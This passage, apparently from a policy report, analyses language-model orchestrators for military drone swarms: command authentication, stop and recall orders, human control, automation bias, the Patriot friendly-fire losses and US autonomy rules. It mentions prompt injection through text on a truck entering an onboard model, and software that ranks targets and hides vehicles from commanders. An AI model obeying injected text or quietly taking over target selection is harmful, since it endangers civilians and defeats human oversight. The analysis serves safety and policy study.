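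If the captured station did have control, the commander broadcasts a signed list of cancelled permissions. Each device that receives the list passes it on and closes any connection named in it. The captured station can still fly the drone until the list arrives, and Rebolo and colleagues assume that an enemy can delay the list. Permissions that expire sooner reduce the danger, but a drone out of contact with headquarters will then stop obeying its own legitimate station sooner.

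The researchers timed how long it takes to cancel one station's control and hand the drone to another. This took about 0.3 seconds when every link was Wi-Fi, and 1.2 to 1.8 seconds when the commander reached the ground station by tactical radio. Setting up a new tactical radio connection between the two took about 16 seconds, in which a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover about 320 metres. An operator would also need time to realise that the enemy controlled the station, which is probably the longest delay. The prototype ran on four ordinary computers, with a tablet in place of the drone and Wi-Fi on the last link in every test. The researchers' security analysis is informal.

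Separate keys and cancelled permissions don't help when the language model itself produces the false command, because the ground station signs any command the model's software sends.

One remedy is for the commander to check the model's finished plan on a map and sign it. The drone then refuses any command outside the signed plan. This would suit a simple flight to the bridge. It would be awkward for an agent that changes its route as it flies, because each change would need another signature, and people would soon start signing without checking.

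### At the aircraft

By the time a command reaches the autopilot, most of the information about its origin is gone, because the autopilot receives a coordinate without the sentence that produced it. It can still reject commands that make no sense at that moment. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) describes a way to check a whole exchange of messages against a formal description of how the exchange should go. The researchers added the checks to ArduPilot and PX4 in simulation and uploaded a mission of 100 points. The checks added little memory use or delay in absolute terms, but the delay was large relative to that of the very fast simulated link.

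Such a check would catch a command that arrives out of order, but it would pass a well-formed mission that sends the aircraft to the wrong bridge. The aircraft also acts on its sensor readings, so a false position signal can move it off course without any command. Comparing satellite navigation with the camera, compass and accelerometer can expose large errors, though small, gradual ones are harder to detect.

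### How hard should it be to stop a drone?

Every defence described so far makes a drone refuse more orders, possibly including genuine orders to stop. If a drone obeys any message telling it to stop, the enemy can disable it with one transmission. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes earlier research showing that false, unprotected MAVLink messages could disable a mission or leave a drone hovering. If the drone requires strong proof that a stop order is genuine, its own side may be unable to call it back when a radio is broken, a key has expired or the only person who can see a school bus on the target bridge is not the authorised commander.

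The balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that a poorly authenticated stop order is genuine. Obeying it does less expected harm than ignoring it when

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{obey}}}{C_{\text{obey}} + C_{\text{ignore}}}$$

where *C*<sub>obey</sub> is the harm from obeying a forged stop and *C*<sub>ignore</sub> the harm from ignoring a genuine one. If killing the people on the bus is 99 times as bad as losing the mission, the drone should stop even if there is only slightly more than a 1 per cent chance that the order is real. For a reconnaissance flight where the two mistakes cost about the same, it should stop only if the order is more likely real than not. Both ratios are invented.

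This calculation is unreliable because the enemy influences *q*. Once the enemy learns that drones obey stop orders with little proof, it will send them constantly, almost none of the stop orders will be genuine, and no mission will finish. If a drone then starts ignoring stop orders, it will ignore the genuine ones too. Armies therefore cannot set a low standard of proof and never revise it.

It helps that "stop" covers several different orders:

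| Order | If the drone obeys a forgery | If it ignores a genuine order | Proof that seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a new target | It may kill the wrong people | The target may escape | The strongest: recent, signed by an authorised commander and confirmed separately |
| Call off an attack | The target may escape | People may die needlessly | Light, and available to many people on the same side |
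| Hold or return | The mission loses time or fails | The drone may fly into danger | Light to moderate |
| Land immediately | The enemy may capture the drone | The drone stays in the air | Stronger than for returning |
| Cut the motors | The drone crashes | A faulty drone may keep flying | Strong |
| Resume after a stop | The forgery cancels a genuine stop | The mission remains halted | As strong as for an attack |

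Ramos Silva and Burke's DroneServer already treats some of these orders differently. It accepts emergency orders to land or return without a confirmation code or a rate limit, but it requires a code to cut the motors. When the drone's reports are missing or out of date, the server still allows orders to land, hold or return, but blocks orders to arm it, launch it or send it somewhere new. These rules are sensible for a civilian drone above a field, but landing is not always the safe choice for a military drone, because landing behind enemy lines would put it in enemy hands.

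Simple compromises fail in the case shown in the last row of the table. Suppose a stop order with weak proof of its source makes the drone hold its fire until it receives strong proof that it may continue. The enemy can then keep the drone from firing by sending one false stop and jamming the reply. If the drone instead continues by itself after two minutes, the enemy has to keep sending false stops, but a soldier who has seen the school bus and has no key can delay the strike by only two minutes.

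Strong proof that a command is genuine can be fast and short, and MAVLink's signature is only 13 bytes. It is harder to get the keys to the people who may need them. A separate recall code would help. Before launch, the commander's computer picks a long random number *r* and stores only its hash, *H(r)*, on the drone. To recall the drone, anyone who holds *r* transmits it, and the drone checks that its hash matches. The code is short enough to repeat over many radios. An enemy who captures the drone cannot recover *r* from *H(r)*, and one who steals *r* can stop that drone but cannot order it to attack. The army could therefore give *r* to far more people than it could give the attack key.

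Rules against old messages also need to distinguish attack orders from stop orders. The Portuguese design discards messages outside a window of 400 milliseconds, although a round trip on its tactical radio took 839 to 968 milliseconds. Discarding late messages is a good rule for attack orders, which may be wrong by the time they arrive, but a stop order that arrives two seconds late is still worth obeying. Binding the stop order to one mission, as the recall code does, keeps an enemy from replaying it on a later flight.

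The other approach is to make stopping the default, so that nobody has to send a stop order. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, the simulated drones could act only after receiving authorisation. They acted in none of the 20 runs where the operator refused it and in all 60 runs where the operator gave it. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 per cent, but the principle is sound. If permission to attack also expires after a few minutes, a commander can call off the attack by not renewing it. An enemy could then stop the attack too, by jamming the renewal, but losing a strike to jamming is not as bad as being unable to stop one.

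### Fewer messages, fewer forgeries?

Some people would avoid the problem by letting the drone make more of the decisions itself. If a drone accepts its only order before launch, a forged order sent during the flight has no effect. Such a drone also keeps working when the enemy jams the link, which is probably the main reason armies want drones of this kind.

The case for making a drone ignore all commands after its first order, as protection against forgery, is strongest when the control link has no authentication or the enemy has stolen the key. If signatures are working, sending more forged commands hardly helps the enemy, because even at a thousand a second, one success would take thousands of years. Such a drone also cannot receive a genuine stop order, so if the first order was forged or the language model chose the wrong bridge as its target, the drone will carry out the order to the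 end.

Onboard autonomy does not prevent prompt injection either. If the language model runs on the aircraft, the text on the truck's board still enters its context, and headquarters has no link through which to notice that the drone has changed course. An onboard program that only recognises trucks and follows a fixed route would not be vulnerable to prompt injection, though a dummy truck could still mislead it.

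A compromise is to let the drone fly, search and avoid obstacles by itself but require a fresh, signed message before it attacks. The enemy then has very few messages to forge, and the attack order can have the strongest authentication. But the drone needs a working link just when it is closest to the enemy's jammers.

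## Would people still control what the drones do?

People would still choose the mission, and an army could still require a person to approve every attack. But a language model directing drones from a spoken order has to make many smaller decisions that a crew used to make, such as which vehicles count as threats and which of those to report to the commander. A commander who approves every attack could therefore still have little control over who is attacked.

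### What meaningful human control requires

Governments have not agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. Most proposed definitions require people to understand what a weapon is likely to do, direct its use and be able to stop it. A commander guarding a bridge with drones would need to know what the drones will treat as a vehicle, decide what they may do to it, and be able to call them off even when the enemy is jamming the link.

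A person can take part in an attack without controlling it. Someone who approves a strike every ten seconds without looking at the pictures does not understand the attacks they are approving. An artillery officer cannot recall a shell, but may have more control over the attack by knowing where the shell will land and who is there.

States dispute the phrase because its meaning affects which weapons they may keep. Requiring a person to approve every shot would forbid automatic defences against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for that, while requiring only that somebody be present would forbid almost nothing. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders more room to decide in advance that a weapon will act by itself. Many governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer "control".

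In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, writes that US air and missile defence systems had operated for about two decades under a similar requirement, "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. The vagueness let developers and commanders confidently claim to meet the requirement even when that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

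### "Keep vehicles off the bridge until dawn"

Suppose the infantry company commander gives this order at midnight to a group of twelve drones, some of them armed. It is a good order by ordinary military standards because it gives the purpose and the time limit and leaves the method to subordinates. A human crew would fill the gaps from its training, the rules of engagement and the evening's briefing, and would ask about anything these didn't cover. The table shows who settles each point under three kinds of control.

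| What the order leaves open | Manual control | Menus | Language-model orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which vehicles? | The operator judges each one on camera | The commander selects types from a list | The model interprets "vehicles", and image software sorts what the cameras see |
| By what means? | The crew chooses within its rules and asks before firing | The commander selects an action, such as "watch" or "block" | The software proposes or selects an action its designers allow |
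| What about ambulances? | The operator notices the markings and asks | They pass if the menu has that option and the commander selects it | They pass if the commander, a fixed rule or the model exempts them |
| Which drones? | Commanders assign crews and aircraft | The commander selects them or accepts automatic selection | The orchestrator assigns them and replaces those with low batteries |
| When to stop? | The crew leaves at an agreed time or when told | The commander enters a time | The model converts "dawn" into a time |

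The word "vehicles" might include bicycles, farm carts and the company's own trucks. Even if the language model interprets the word sensibly, the mission can go wrong because the image software may not recognise an ambulance in the dark.

The phrase "keep off" could mean anything from giving a warning to firing a missile. A drone hovering over the road with a bright light may be enough to turn a civilian driver back. If the driver keeps going, a person or a machine has to decide whether to let the car cross, and the commander has neither authorised nor forbidden killing the driver.

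Even "dawn" is ambiguous. The sky is light enough to see about half an hour before sunrise, so two reasonable interpretations could end the mission thirty minutes apart. The commander may also have meant the order to lapse early if the company withdrew across the bridge at four. A crew that had attended the briefing would know this, but somebody would have to include it in the model's context.

Menus cover only the questions that their designers thought of, so there is no option for ambulances if the designers forgot them. But the commander can at least see the available options, whereas nothing reminds people who speak an order of what they have left out.

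### How the choice of target moves to software

Suppose the commander approves a cautious plan for the bridge. The drones will watch both approaches, warn oncoming vehicles and request permission before firing, and nobody has authorised them to attack autonomously.

The model interprets "vehicles" as anything with an engine. The image software labels four of them on the east road. The orchestrator ranks the four by threat and shows the commander only the highest-ranked one, to avoid distracting him or her. It has already moved an armed drone within range, so firing is now the quickest way to stop that vehicle. At 3.40 the screen displays the message "Military truck, 94 per cent confidence, 40 seconds from the bridge. Engage?"

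The commander can still refuse. But software has identified the truck, picked it out of four vehicles, made an attack the easiest option and left 40 seconds for the decision. If the truck is really an ambulance, the commander has only that label and whatever the picture shows to judge by. These details are invented, but each step is an ordinary feature that designers might add to reduce the commander's workload.

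A small change to the plan would remove the approval too. Suppose the commander tires of the messages and tells the drones to stop any military vehicle that ignores a warning. The drones would then choose their own targets from a description, which would make them an autonomous weapon system under the US directive, even if the commander only wanted fewer interruptions.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this as a general trend, in which AI takes over parts of a judgement without replacing the human decision outright. One American example is the Maven Smart System, which finds and organises possible targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had over 2,000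 support staff. Much of that staff's work was presumably routine, but some of it must have involved judgement.

People can also make decisions about strikes long in advance by choosing the software's settings. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli program that generated possible targets in Gaza, had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made the most important decision when they accepted those levels, before any particular person appeared on a screen.

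### How many drones can one person supervise?

A person supervising several drones divides their attention among them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", the time it can work without attention. The number of robots that one person can operate is called the fan-out. In the simplest model it is

$$N = \frac{\text{time a vehicle can be left alone}}{\text{time each interaction takes}} + 1$$

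If each drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle at most 10 drones (90 ÷ 10 + 1). While the first drone flies alone, the operator can spend 10 seconds on each of the nine others and return to the first just as it needs help.

Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that one operator can handle more robots when each can be left alone for longer and when interactions are shorter. In combat, jamming, smoke and moving targets reduce the time a drone can safely be left alone, while poor pictures, noise and fatigue make each interaction longer. If the safe time alone falls to 30 seconds and the interaction time rises to 20 seconds, the formula gives 2.5, so the operator can supervise two drones properly.

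Security checks also take time. If every interaction included a 15-second challenge from the code table, each would need 25 seconds of attention instead of 10. The limit would fall from ten drones to four, even if combat had no other effect.

The formula also assumes that drones need help one at a time. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state a related assumption, that the robots perform independent tasks. At the bridge, one convoy could set off alerts on five drones at once. If the operator took 10 seconds with each, the last drone would wait 40 seconds, and by then the truck in the earlier example would be on the bridge.

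*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds but the operator trusts it for only 40, the operator will supervise five drones, although the machines would allow ten. If the operator trusts each drone for 190 seconds, the formula gives twenty, but any of them could have a problem for up to 100 seconds before the operator looks. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

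An orchestrator gets past the limit by letting the operator treat a group as one vehicle. With the original figures, one person could command ten groups of ten drones, or 100 aircraft. But in every 100 seconds, the operator still has only 10 seconds for each group, an average of one second per drone. One person can command this many drones only because the system hides some of the detail. The screen might show that the north group is searching, but not that one of its drones has mistaken an ambulance for a truck.

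### One commander and about a hundred vehicles

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At its final exercise, in November 2021, one person at a time commanded a large group of small aircraft and ground robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

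The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and used hand controllers to select tactics, such as surveying a building, on a three-dimensional map. The system did not use a language model. The commander could choose the vehicles for a task or leave the choice to the software. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments, according to engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024). In one session, the opening plan used eight tactics to send out 91 vehicles, an average of about eleven per tactic.

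Every five seconds, a program estimated the commander's workload, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. About 3 per cent of the estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload. Older research might suggest a higher share. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier studies workload rose with the number of ground robots and performance often suffered.

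The overloads came in clusters. In the first 35 minutes of a session for distinguished visitors, the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. After the visitors left, the figure fell to just under 5 per cent. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get only 30 simulated vehicles working. Faults can evidently overload a commander more than the number of vehicles does, and an enemy would try hard to cause them.

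One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software's automatic choice of vehicles. The software treated real and simulated aircraft alike, so in one session the commander had to pick out only simulated ones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake might have endangered the safety crew. Automatic selection saves work only while the commander trusts it enough not to check it, which is the effect of trust that Perkins and colleagues describe.

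The trial had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Looking was a large part of their job, but the headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model to estimate the load on the commanders' vision. Stress probably inflated some of the other estimates. One person commanded the swarm, but other people changed batteries, watched for danger and ran the computer that passed on the commands.

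The larger problem for human control is that the trial measured the commanders' workload but not whether they caught the software's mistakes. A light workload could mean that a commander had stopped checking. The commanders also had less to check than they would in a real battle. Printed tags that the robots' cameras could read stood in for hostile fighters and civilians, so nobody had to decide whether a dark shape on a road was an ambulance.

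The interface also used a synthetic voice to report failures, with messages such as "Surveil failed". The researchers recorded the commanders' workload, stress and fatigue, but these measurements do not show whether the voice changed how much the commanders trusted the system. An army could test this by giving operators the same reports, including some with errors, as speech and as text, and comparing how many errors they catch in each format.

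### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 22 March, killing its two crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004). Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

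In the first case, a battery's software misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired under self-defence rules. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, attributes the loss to several failures that compounded each other.

Commanders then added a human step meant to give people a second look. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker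 found the F/A-18 instead.

The order came from the right person, who had the authority to give it, and the words arrived intact. Its effect depended on a setting the director had forgotten or never knew about. Readback would not have helped. A spoken order to drones could fail in the same way. "Move closer to the truck" is harmless if the drones are only watching, but could start an attack if they have standing permission to fire on trucks within 500 metres.

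Patriot crews also had very few real threats to find. In the first 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to a Pentagon advisory board cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false threats alongside the nine real ones. Most of the traffic on a bridge near a town would also be harmless.

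Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that almost any aircraft was bound to be friendly because the coalition controlled the sky (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*). People can use a fact like that even if the identification software can't, but only if they have time to think before the system fires.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the shot after launch. Hawley thought this unfair. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, which was to trust the system without question. The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That restored human control, but there is often too little time to get permission to shoot at a ballistic missile.

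Hawley thinks automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, where operators can also fail by trusting it too little. He mainly objects to expecting people to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours and then step in within seconds. The general responsible for air-defence training described the duty as nearly 24 hours of boredom "followed by one minute of panic". Watching a bridge until dawn would be the same sort of work.

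### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore leave soldiers too trusting of AI.

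Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong.

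In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice is wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that the public would follow it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent.

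This is fairly good news for armies, though training may not explain the cadets' results. The researchers tested the public in 2022, before most people had used a language model, and the cadets three years later. Patriot crews also had to stay alert through long shifts in a war. The cadets were students answering a 12-minute survey, so it cannot show how they would perform when tired on a long night shift.

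The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is hard to interpret because it may include trials in which participants already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper describes counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet it reports 1,592 such trials for the public, which is about as many as there would be if every easier round with AI advice were counted.

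Rejecting good advice can kill people. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. An orchestrator could likewise correctly identify an ambulance that a frightened commander has misidentified.

The experiment's results are probably too optimistic for the bridge, for two reasons. First, participants studied the aircraft and answered before they saw any advice, whereas a commander who receives a picture already labelled "military truck" has not formed an opinion beforehand. Second, the experiment left out errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. If the orchestrator never shows the commander the other three vehicles on the east road, the commander has no recommendation about them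 to reject.

More accurate software will not necessarily improve human supervision. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate orchestrator would make fewer mistakes, but its commander might catch a smaller share of them.

### The case for plain language

General Donovan's case for plain language in the AVO contest is strongest when an order includes constraints. The bridge order looks much safer if the commander says, "Stop military trucks, let ambulances and civilians cross, do not fire without asking me, and finish at 6.10." Saying this takes about ten seconds. A menu might need several screens for the same order, and might have no option for one of the conditions.

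Giving orders in plain language could also reduce a commander's workload. In the OFFSET trial, picking vehicles one by one raised that workload, and automatic selection avoided the increase. A commander who does not have to search menus can spend more time looking at the bridge.

An orchestrator could leave better records too. It can log every step from the order to the approval, whereas after a spoken order between people, investigators may have only memories of what the speaker meant. The human crews that an orchestrator would replace also mishear orders, get tired and shoot at the wrong things.

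The argument about constraints seems sound but incomplete. Stating a condition is useful, but the condition is reliable only if the system turns it into a rule that the model cannot override, like the geofence in the DroneServer trials. Some conditions cannot easily become rules. To follow "Let ambulances cross", a drone has to recognise an ambulance at night, and rewording the order won't help its camera do that.

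The evidence on workload supports orchestrators more than plain-language orders. OFFSET's commanders controlled their vehicles with menus and prepared plans, and gave the software no spoken orders. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* describes it as uncertain whether voice control speeds up command or just adds another layer. Checking the model's interpretation of an order will also take up some of the time saved in giving it.

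Records help investigators, but a record of an approval does not show that the person understood what they approved. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director's words were clear enough, but the Army board still blamed the director for a shot that nobody at headquarters had meant to order. A detailed log could make it easier to blame the last person who pressed a button, even if the software made most of the choices.

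In a statement published by the Defense Innovation Unit, Donovan wanted the person in charge to keep understanding the system, but he also wanted to act "at increased speed and tempo" to overwhelm an enemy. Those aims conflict whenever an army uses the time it saves to give more orders instead of checking the ones it has given.

### What a confirmation screen would have to show

Because a readback would miss a misunderstanding, the screen has to show what the drones will actually do. For the bridge order, it would need:

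- a map of the bridge, with the line at which the drones will react to a vehicle;
- the kinds of vehicle the order covers and the kinds that may pass, including ambulances and the company's own trucks;
- what the drones may do without asking, and what needs permission;
- which drones will go, which of them carry weapons, and what they will stop watching in order to do this job;
- the finishing time on the clock, and what each drone will do if it loses its link before then;
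- a mark beside every detail that the software supplied and the commander did not say.

The last item may save the most time, because the commander already knows what they said and can go straight to the software's additions. It would also expose a guess that looks like part of the order, such as a finishing time of 6.40 when the commander meant 6.10.

If any later order to move a drone or change its status would allow a weapon to fire, the screen also has to show this before the commander confirms. In the Patriot case, the tactical director needed a warning that making the launchers ready would cause an immediate launch.

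The system should ask the commander about the most dangerous gaps in an order without offering a default answer. If the screen already says "ambulances: allow", a tired commander may accept it without thinking about how the drones will recognise one. The question "What should the drones do if they can't tell whether a vehicle is an ambulance?" requires a decision. The system should ask only a few such questions, because a commander who faces thirty will soon answer without reading them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs encouraged people to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

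Reading all this might take a minute, which is fine at midnight but too long when a truck is 40 seconds from the bridge. A request to fire should show much less information. It should show the picture before the software's label, so that the commander forms an opinion first, as the cadets did. It should then show why the software classified the vehicle as military, who else is nearby and what the drones can do short of firing. If the commander does not answer in time, the drone should hold its fire.

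An army can test whether such a screen works by putting mistakes into the plans on purpose. Some plans would leave out the exemption for ambulances, and others would show the wrong bridge or list a drone as cleared to fire when nobody had cleared it. The testers would count how many of the flawed plans the commanders catch and how many sound plans they reject. The test should include commanders who are several hours into a night shift and have just approved twenty sound plans.

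## What do US rules and AI suppliers require?

US policy requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must approve most weapons that choose their own targets. Some AI companies have set stricter limits on their models but have few ways to enforce them. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two such limits.

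### What the 2023 directive requires

The main rule is the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires an appropriate level of human judgment for both semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, but it does not define that level. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on where the weapon operates.

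People can exercise that judgment long before an attack. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy any tanks it finds in an uninhabited valley over the next twenty minutes has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. That may meet the standard even if the commander never sees the tanks. The same order would be much harder to justify over a town, where the commander cannot know in advance who will be near the tanks.

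Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

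Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of drones deployed on operations, even if the attack is not sudden or massed. A swarm that shoots down enemy drones approaching it could therefore skip the senior review, though it would still need testing and a legal review.

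The tests have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. None of the published drone trials with language models comes close to that. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no pass rate. The military must test again after software changes, and must repeat the senior review if the new algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones. Switching to a newer language model might well count as such a change, because the new model could interpret "vehicles" differently with no change on the commander's screen.

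The interface must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Designers must also protect a weapon against interference by unauthorized people, with stronger protection where interference could do more harm, and any AI in the weapon should withstand spoofing. A tester could reasonably fail an orchestrator that obeyed any clear voice. But the directive does not mention cloned voices or specify how a system should authenticate a spoken order, so the result would depend largely on the tester's judgment.

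It has no separate rule for a lost control link either. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone that loses its link but stays within those constraints may therefore continue. If the enemy started jamming at half past three while armed drones were guarding the bridge, a semi-autonomous drone could finish attacking a truck the commander had already selected, but could not go on to another. An approved autonomous drone could keep selecting trucks until dawn.

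The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to reduce the resulting risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level. It adds that this does not mean eliminating the risk by never attacking.

### When an orchestrator becomes part of the weapon

The directive was written with missiles and drones in mind more than software that stands between a commander and a whole group of them. Applied to the bridge mission, its definitions give roughly these results:

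| Order, and what the orchestrator does | Likely class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The drones are unarmed and only search and report | Outside the directive | No |
| The commander marks a truck, and the software picks a drone to attack it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The software picks one vehicle out of four and asks permission to attack it | Semi-autonomous, if the commander really makes the selection | Probably not |
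| "Attack the column on the bridge" | Semi-autonomous while the column stays together | No, but unclear once it scatters |
| "Stop any military vehicle that ignores a warning" | Autonomous, if stopping includes firing | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |

When the commander marks the truck, the orchestrator is an interface. It selects which drone flies, but that doesn't change the target.

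The third case, in which software ranks four vehicles and hides three of them, is harder to judge under the directive. The directive's examples of what a semi-autonomous weapon may do include prioritizing targets, but only those the operator has already selected. That list is not exhaustive, so it does not forbid the third case. But the software would have made most of the selection before the commander saw anything.

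Just Security gives an example close to the fourth case. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to take cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. An orchestrator built to adapt its plan would probably try, and could easily target a tank that was never part of the formation. A safer orchestrator would request a new selection from the commander, and break off the attack if jamming prevented an answer.

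One way to tell whether an orchestrator is an interface or part of the weapon is to ask whether two orchestrators, both working correctly, could send drones against different targets when given the same order in the same situation. If they could, the orchestrator helps select the target, and officials should review it as part of the weapon. The directive contains no such test. It takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, and Just Security argues that definitions centred on individual weapons may fit poorly when the autonomy lies in a network connecting many weapons.

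With plain-language orders, a single sentence can move the same drones from the third case to the fifth. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only systems that have no mode intended for autonomous action. Combatant commanders must also ensure that their forces use weapons only as approved. An orchestrator that can pass the fifth order to armed drones therefore arguably needs senior review, even if commanders rarely give such orders. Developers have some room to disagree because of the word "intended". They would have much less room if a fixed rule blocked the orchestrator from sending armed drones any order that describes only a kind of target.

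How a military uses a weapon can also keep it in the semi-autonomous class. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to engage, according to Just Security. A force can drop such a practice faster than engineers can redesign a drone.

These requirements may not yet apply to the Pentagon's orchestrator contest. Formal development begins only after early design work, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. But a prototype counts as fielded once a unit uses it in operations.

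### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards. The update had to support adopting AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

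The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article based on Washington Post reporting, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

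The memorandum could make the new directive stricter by requiring AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone while the enemy is jamming its link. If the Pentagon took the definition literally, a drone that kept selecting targets after losing its link would not be controllable, although the 2023 directive allows officials to approve such a drone. The memorandum does not explain how the definition applies when communications fail, so the Pentagon may well read it more loosely.

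Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States depends on other countries for bases and overflight permission, and he also warned that an enemy could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a host country so that its government withdraws that permission. A forged order to a drone swarm would be one way to do this, and a single forgery might be enough.

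Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. One question was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which helped launch the orchestrator contest, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. In the letter, he opposed only changes to the directive that would speed up fielding but weaken testing or human judgment.

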